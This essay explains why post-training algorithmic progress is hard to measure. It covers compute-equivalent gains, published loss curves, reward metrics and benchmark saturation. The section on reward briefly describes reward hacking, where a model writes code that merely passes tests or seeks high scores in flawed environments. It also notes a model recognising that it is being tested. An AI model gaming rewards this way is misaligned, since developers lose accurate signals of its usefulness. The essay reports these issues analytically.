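# Obstacles to measuring the rate of post-training algorithmic progress

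## How algorithmic progress is measured in pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the network processes a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the network's average error on text kept out of training, so lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

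All later training is post-training. According to Lambert's lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the term originated at OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The lecture sorts post-training methods into three groups. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer trains the base model on demonstrations of good answers. In learning from human preferences, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

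For some years, post-training used little compute. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) set the pattern of training on demonstrations, then training a reward model on human comparisons, then running reinforcement learning against that reward model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this took about 0.3% of the compute used for pretraining, and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1%.

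That began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the compute spent on training it and with the compute spent on each answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with a recipe centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. For a preliminary version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of it in early 2024 and an estimated 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. A measure that covers only pretraining therefore leaves out most of the compute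 these companies now spend on training.

Compute here means the number of individual additions and multiplications (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. Models get better partly because companies use more compute and partly because they find ways to use it better. Algorithmic progress is the second kind of improvement, which allows the same compute to produce a better model, or less compute to produce an equally good one. Forecasters want to know its rate because it affects what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether progress would then accelerate on its own. It did in 49% of simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of the total.

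### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers convert algorithmic improvements into compute because there is no obvious way to compare, for example, a drop in loss from 3.1 to 2.9 with a ten-point rise on a mathematics test. In the procedure Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using compute C for each, and measure the performance of both. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the new result. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

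Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the same ratio as a function. For an old method and a new one, f(C) is the number for which

new method on C / f(C) compute = old method on C compute,

where the equals sign means equal performance. The two definitions agree, since the C′/C of the four steps is f(C′). The function has the advantage of leaving open whether the gain is the same at every level of compute.

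Suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and two years later a new method reaches it with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Then f(10²⁴) = 10²⁴ / (2.5 × 10²³) = 4. A gain of 4x over two years is 2x a year, so the compute needed for that loss has halved every twelve months. This result applies only to that loss, and the gain could be different at a hundredth of the compute or a hundred times as much.

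The size of a gain also depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results. Where a post-trained model beat a larger model without the same post-training, they took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For InstructGPT, this gave more than 3,900x at following instructions, more than 130x on some other language tasks, and no gain on many others. The same training procedure produced all of these results, and averaging them would make little sense. This problem hardly arises in pretraining, because researchers have mostly agreed to measure performance by loss.

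### The historical baseline: about 3x a year

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three long-established text benchmarks (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank), including 25 models that they evaluated themselves. For about 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training data size that the analysis needed.

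They began from a known scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a parameter or a token counts for more in 2020 than in 2015. Fitting the equation to the data gives the two growth rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of these rates. As a hypothetical example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted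 the loss of models left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, a fall of nearly 3x a year. The published version gives a wide 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to 64x down to about 1.5x a year. Their preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling all the main versions gives 7.5. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x. They present this figure as a naive extrapolation, and no single comparison in the data shows a gain anywhere near that large. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than algorithms did.

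The rate of 3x a year is a historical baseline for pretraining up to 2023, judged by loss, and it excludes post-training by design. Even within those limits it may be far off. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by one of the paper's authors, goes through its weaknesses. The equation includes only the date, so it treats all laboratories at a given moment as having equally good methods, which is false. In a critique that the essay calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", Parker Whitfill concludes that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

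Later estimates that include some post-training are mostly higher than 3x a year. The essay's best guess for all training together is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. These figures cover a different period and a different kind of outcome from the 3x, so the difference between them doesn't measure what post-training added.

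### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations that could add up to a 22,000x gain. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models since 2017, and replaced its activation function, normalisation, position encoding, learning-rate schedule and optimiser with older versions, one at a time. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations gave a gain of less than 2x. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM, the type of network that the transformer displaced, gave 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x, so the gains partly overlapped.

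The researchers found the missing progress when they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss. The transformer was 7.9x more efficient at an easy loss target and 29x more efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to larger runs gives an advantage of about 77x at 2017 compute budgets, and 352x for an early transformer over the LSTM at 2023 budgets (around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP). The 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes another 3.7x, and it also matters more in larger runs.

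The slopes of the two curves explain this. Suppose the loss above the irreducible floor falls as C^(−p) under the old method and as C^(−q) under the new. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If the exponents are the same, the gain is constant, as it was in the comparison between older and newer transformers. If q is a third larger than p, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8, even without any new algorithms.

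*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, shows how an innovation whose advantage grows with scale can distort the measured trend. In its example, the field switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the method of Ho and colleagues would measure an extra 10x of algorithmic progress over those seven years, or about 1.4x a year, even though the algorithms didn't change after the switch.

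Adding up everything they could account for, Gundlach and colleagues reach a total of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They compare this total with the 22,000x in the earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, but that figure starts in 2014, so the yearly rates of 2.1x and 2.8x are a fairer comparison. The two studies find fairly similar speeds but differ on the source of the progress, and so on what would happen if training runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, estimates that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025 would have lengthened the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining progress would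 have come from the switch to the transformer.

The weak point of this work is how far it extrapolates. The experiments show that the gap widens with scale, but the largest networks had under 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's essay. The 352x figure for 2023 is therefore a projection about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in either exponent becomes large over that range.

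Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. The zero assumes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts is the same at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought cites two other studies in which the advantage rises with compute, one putting it at 7x for runs of 10²² FLOP and the other at 20x for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Either way, a rate of algorithmic progress is defined only for a given starting method and a given amount of compute at which the methods are compared.

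Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way to remove the effect of compute growth from estimates of algorithmic progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 on 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, with new methods, on 3 × 10²⁵. The natural way to measure the gain is to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3x. But the larger run favors the new methods. So the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

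The natural calculation gives f(10²⁶) and the corrected one gives f(2.5 × 10²⁵). Both are valid for different questions, and the corrected figure is the relevant one for how fast AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, in which case compute has little time to grow between measurements and the bias stays small. The bias may be larger in an estimate that spans a decade, as the baseline does, because compute has much longer to grow. Outsiders cannot make the correction from published results, because it requires an extra training run with the company's newest methods.

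### What the pretraining method relies on

Despite these disputes, pretraining researchers agree on what they are trying to estimate and roughly how to estimate it. They can do so because they have known compute, a stable measure of the outcome, a common starting point, and a smooth curve from compute to outcome.

Ho and colleagues knew approximately how much compute each model used because for years papers reported a model's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on, which can be multiplied to estimate FLOP. But companies publish so little about their post-training compute that Epoch AI's essay finds no reliable trend. The main estimate its author knows of is an informal figure of 3x a year from Anthropic, given without reasoning.

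The outcome was loss on the same bodies of text, measured in the same unit throughout the period. Post-training has no equivalent, since loss on ordinary text does not capture what reinforcement learning adds, and the benchmarks people use instead saturate too soon to show a long trend. One attempt to solve this problem is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. A single ECI value means nothing on its own, but Epoch AI holds that the difference between two models' values is meaningful.

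Every pretraining run starts from a network with random parameters and no capabilities, so the model learns everything it knows using that run's compute. Post-training starts from a base model, which varies by company and year, so a better result may be due to the base model rather than the post-training.

Researchers can calculate C′ because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. They can use a scaling law to estimate the loss a 2015 network would reach on a 2023 budget, without training it. For reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean function from compute to performance gain. There may be no single smooth function, because a model has to solve some of its problems by itself before the training has any successes to reinforce.

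## Published loss figures and the lack of a similar metric for post-training

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their newest models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives loss figures for the models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded with a loss curve going back to Claude 1 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders have tested most of these models, so anyone can now check how closely loss tracks what a finished model can do.

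### What the two companies published

Both companies report log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the whole text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. Raising e to the power L gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each point. A log-perplexity of 0.90 corresponds to about 2.5 options, and 0.76 to about 2.1.

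OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. It deliberately keeps this code out of the training data so that a model cannot lower its loss by memorising the test, according to an account of GPT-4.5 by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. In the same report, Anthropic's figures fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026.

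Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that Claude predicts text better than GPT. Kaplan warns that each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Some text is easier to predict, such as code full of repeated passages. Loss is also an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. If two equally good models both assign a file a total of 900 on the −ln p scale, the loss is 0.90 for the model whose tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for the one whose tokenizer splits it into 900 longer tokens.

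Yearly declines also can't be compared directly, since a fall of 0.02 on one scale may represent a larger improvement than the same fall on the other. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, meaning whether and when each curve bends and by what factor its slope changes.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki holds that most AI techniques harness the intelligence produced by one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, so the predictor's quality is the most important thing to track. According to 机器之心, he sees practical advantages in doing so. One number summarises a broad range of abilities, does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and may warn of abilities that no existing test reveals. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

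He also links levels of loss to abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of around 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The link to mathematics was observed after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Loss figures are much better for predicting the next model's loss than for predicting what that model will be able to do.

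Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits, partly defined by loss, and to commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and he cites pairs of models with nearly the same loss but very different abilities.

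### Nearly equal loss, unequal capability

The capability scores in Kaplan's comparison are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below gives the figures from 机器之心's report and adds Epoch AI's scores for the same models, with 90% intervals, as an outside check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
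|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed point of the scale) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

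The two indices agree within about two points on every model, so Anthropic's scoring method does not explain the pattern. The loss fell by 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, while the AECI score rose by 22 points. By comparison, the best models without long reasoning had been gaining about 6 ECI points a year. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 AECI points below it. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

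Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. This is very likely right, because something other than better text prediction must have produced most of the 22 points, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the main known difference between these models. The table therefore shows that post-training can add a great deal of capability that loss does not measure.

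The table does not show how much of that gain is algorithmic progress, because it doesn't list the compute used for each model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have reached o3's score with a much better recipe, or with an ordinary recipe and far more compute, and the numbers would look the same. Equal loss also doesn't prove that the models share a base model, although it makes this more plausible.

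o1 and o3 also write out long reasoning before they answer, while GPT-4o does not, so part of the difference between the models comes from compute spent on each question after training. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and the use of reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. Loss figures cannot separate these effects, because measuring loss doesn't involve generating text. Outside researchers who convert the gap between GPT-4o and o3 into a compute-equivalent gain have to estimate both the training compute and the effect of longer outputs.

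Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.6 Sonnet are the only pair in the table with equal loss in which neither model reasons at length. The later model scores only 3 or 4 points higher, and Epoch AI's interval for it extends down to 129.9, which would mean no gain. This comparison has the fewest differences between models, but it is too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

### The break in 2026

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve, leaving out the unreleased model (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from 4 to 10.

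OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but capability continued to rise at its previous pace. ECI did not start rising faster at about the same time, as it should have if loss and capability moved together. Neither did METR's own index, the MCI, which appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The reverse happened with o1 and o3 in 2024 and 2025, when capability rose while OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

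Kinniment, Shetty and their colleague Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. Models can write at length on ECI and MCI, so both kinds of improvement raise their scores, whereas only better prediction lowers the loss. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

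If the hypothesis is right, a capability index can rise at a steady rate while the source of the gains changes. Better use of long reasoning could have sustained the trend in 2025, and better base models could have sustained it in 2026. This would make post-training's contribution hard to measure from a capability trend, because it could halve without changing the trend's slope. One test would be to rescore all the models under the same limit on output tokens and see whether the 2026 break then appears in the capability scores.

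gw (2026), commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI was widely known to have had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. A model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, then put two years of research into use at once. On this account, the rate of 0.022 a year is unusually low, and the factor of seven partly reflects OpenAI's earlier stall.

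Anthropic's curve gives this reading some support. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that part of the difference may come from Anthropic's steadier progress beforehand. As a rough check using only end points from 机器之心's report, loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 0.018 a year. It fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to the internal model of November, or 0.043 a year, which is a little over twice as fast. But nearly half of the recent fall (0.012) is the step from Fable 5.2 to the November model, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on a model Anthropic has not released.

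### Doubts about OpenAI's measurements

Part of the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve could come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o, and this tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. As in the example of the 900-token file, such a change raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so uncorrected figures would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 is more reliable because all four came after the change.

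The amount of held-out text is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. A related criticism is that OpenAI tested only on code. Newer models train on more code than older ones did, so they could improve faster on code than they do in general. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a benchmark built from many kinds of text, because perplexity on one kind may not carry over to another.

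In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the criticism on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the figures so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. Results on the three collections were strongly correlated, and choosing one over another hardly changed his conclusions. This makes the code-only test look less worrying, although it cannot confirm OpenAI's own numbers.

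Ivanov's main result bears directly on post-training. He fitted a linear equation,

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model),

which accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. The coefficient c gives the rise in ECI per year among models whose base models are equally good at predicting text. It comes to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace (52%) remains when loss is held fixed.

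This is the closest thing to a measured rate for everything after pretraining. But the 6.9 points include gains from any growth in reinforcement learning compute and any increase in answer length, as well as from better recipes. They are also points on an index, and converting them into a compute-equivalent gain would require a curve relating post-training compute to ECI. Ivanov himself is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

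### How companies could distort loss

Kaplan's other objections are to using loss as a limit. 机器之心 reports that he sees several ways for a company to make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Making loss look worse would do a company little commercial harm, because customers do not pay for low loss, but to make a capability score look worse, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

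A limit on loss would also push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. They could move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the base model's published loss would not reflect it. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic post-trained four models in the same period and ran an automated audit of their misbehaviour. Models with stronger base models had lower (better) scores, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

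These objections matter less for measuring past progress, because no company had a reason to inflate its loss before anyone proposed a limit. A bigger problem is that a company could move next-token training to a later stage. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is therefore partly the company's choice, and reclassifying training could look like progress in one or the other.

### Why reward cannot take the place of loss

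Reinforcement learning does produce a number that developers watch as closely as loss, the average reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is just the share of attempts that succeed. In symbols,

J = average of r(x, y), over tasks x from a set D and answers y generated by the model.

Loss depends only on the model and a fixed text that somebody else wrote. Average reward depends on the set of tasks D, the rule r that scores the answers, and the answers y, and each of these differs between companies or changes during training.

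Post-training scores depend on the choice of tasks. A success rate of 60% on competition mathematics has no fixed relation to 60% on repairing software, and a developer can raise the average by adding easy problems. Microsoft AI (2026) plots the reinforcement learning of its model MAI-Thinking-1 as performance on chosen tasks and describes steady gains over many thousands of training steps. Such a curve is useful for comparing moments within that run, but it can't be compared with another company's curve for other tasks. Loss also depends on the choice of test text, but Ivanov's three very different collections of text ranked models in much the same way, and there is little reason to expect that of three arbitrary sets of tasks.

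The set of tasks also changes as the model improves. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem and strengthen the better ones. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers replace it. For example, a model might improve from 50% to 80% on its first set of problems, then solve only 50% of a harder set that the developer brings in. The reward curve ends where it began, although the model is much better. Developers could solve this by keeping the old problems for testing, but those problems would then be a benchmark, with all of a benchmark's weaknesses.

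In pretraining, the text the model learns from doesn't depend on its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so what it can learn depends on what it already does. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it 0.01% of the time has about a 0.16% chance. Two models that look almost equally bad at the start can therefore improve at very different speeds on the same compute. This makes it hard to calculate C′, the compute an old method would have needed to match a new one. Researchers can fit smooth reward curves within a controlled setup, but those curves are specific to a particular base model and set of tasks.

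Success rates have a ceiling, and they become uninformative before they reach it. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures but moves the average by only one point. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and the score can't reflect improvement beyond that point. Loss also has a limit, the irreducible term E in the scaling law, but OpenAI's curve was still falling in November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as evidence that pretraining can still yield gains.

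Finally, a model can earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a program that checks code by running tests will reward code written to pass those particular tests. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training on even one flawed environment can amplify a model's tendency to seek a high score. Reward then rises while usefulness stays flat or falls. A model can't game its loss this way on text outside its training data, because it can lower that loss only by giving the actual next tokens a higher probability.

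### Possible substitutes

One candidate for a similar metric is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Pass@k can thus detect abilities that a single attempt would usually miss, including those of a base model before reinforcement learning.

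The size of the measured gain in pass@k depends on k. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate on every problem from 2% to 90%. Pass@1 rises by 88 points, but pass@100 rises by only 13, because it already stood at 87%. Both results are correct, since pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@100 is closer to measuring what the model can do at all. Guessing also scores well when k is large. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random answers give a pass@20 above 99%.

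The likelihood a model assigns to correct solutions resembles loss more closely. A researcher takes a worked solution written by a person and calculates the average −ln p of its tokens. This number changes smoothly and has no ceiling that matters in practice. But most problems have many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones the model itself produces more likely. A model could go from solving a problem 20% of the time to 90% while assigning the person's solution a lower probability than before, which would worsen its likelihood score.

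To avoid this, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all correct solutions. That sum is the success rate, p, which has most of the same problems as reward. Using −ln p instead of p helps when success rates are low. Progress from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 changes −ln p by 2.3, the same as progress from 10% to 100%, while p itself changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. But measuring a success rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of attempts at each problem, and a single problem with no observed successes makes the average infinite. The researcher also has to choose which problems to include, and the formula provides no basis for that choice.

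A capability index such as ECI eases this last difficulty because it does not depend on any single benchmark. It can reflect gains from post-training, as the scores of o1 and o3 show. But all its information comes from benchmark scores, so it is only as good as they are.

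## How saturation and contamination distort benchmark scores

Saturation and contamination are the benchmark faults that matter most for measuring progress. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when its questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recalling them. Saturation makes progress look slower than it is, while contamination often makes it look faster, and a benchmark can have both faults at once.

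### Why a score near the ceiling hides progress

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A simple version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose ability rises by exactly 1 unit a year and the first model scores 50%. Its successors score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, although progress hasn't slowed at all.

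A researcher can straighten the curve by converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise by 1 every year in this example. But the measurement also gets noisier near the ceiling. With 500 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.3 at 98%. At 99.8%, where the model misses one question, the standard error is about 1.0, as large as a year's progress. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and a compute-equivalent gain has only a lower bound, because any budget large enough to bring the old method to 100% counts as a match.

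The ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of abstract puzzles meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, have become saturated one after another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, for five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from October and November 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores only 2 points lower than those models on ARC-AGI-1, but 14 points lower than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

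The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test, which separates the models again but ends the time series, because scores on different tests aren't comparable. To join the two series, researchers need models that score well clear of the floor and ceiling on both tests, and there may be few. Inkling 2 Small, for example, is near the ceiling on ARC-AGI-1 (96.5%) and near the floor on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55%). The tests may also measure different abilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores below Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-2 (78.1% against 81.7%) but above it on ARC-AGI-3 (5.81% against 2.55%).

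Benchmark makers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark also tends to start low, leaving later models a lot of room for easy gains. Scores can therefore rise steeply on each replacement benchmark even if progress in general is steady. Several benchmarks can also saturate with a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

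### ARC-AGI-3 under two setups

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

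A setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard and an adapted harness. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its context window. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported how these two features affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

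| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% gives a gain of 92 points in about two months. On the standard setup alone, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points come from the change of harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies as the source of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

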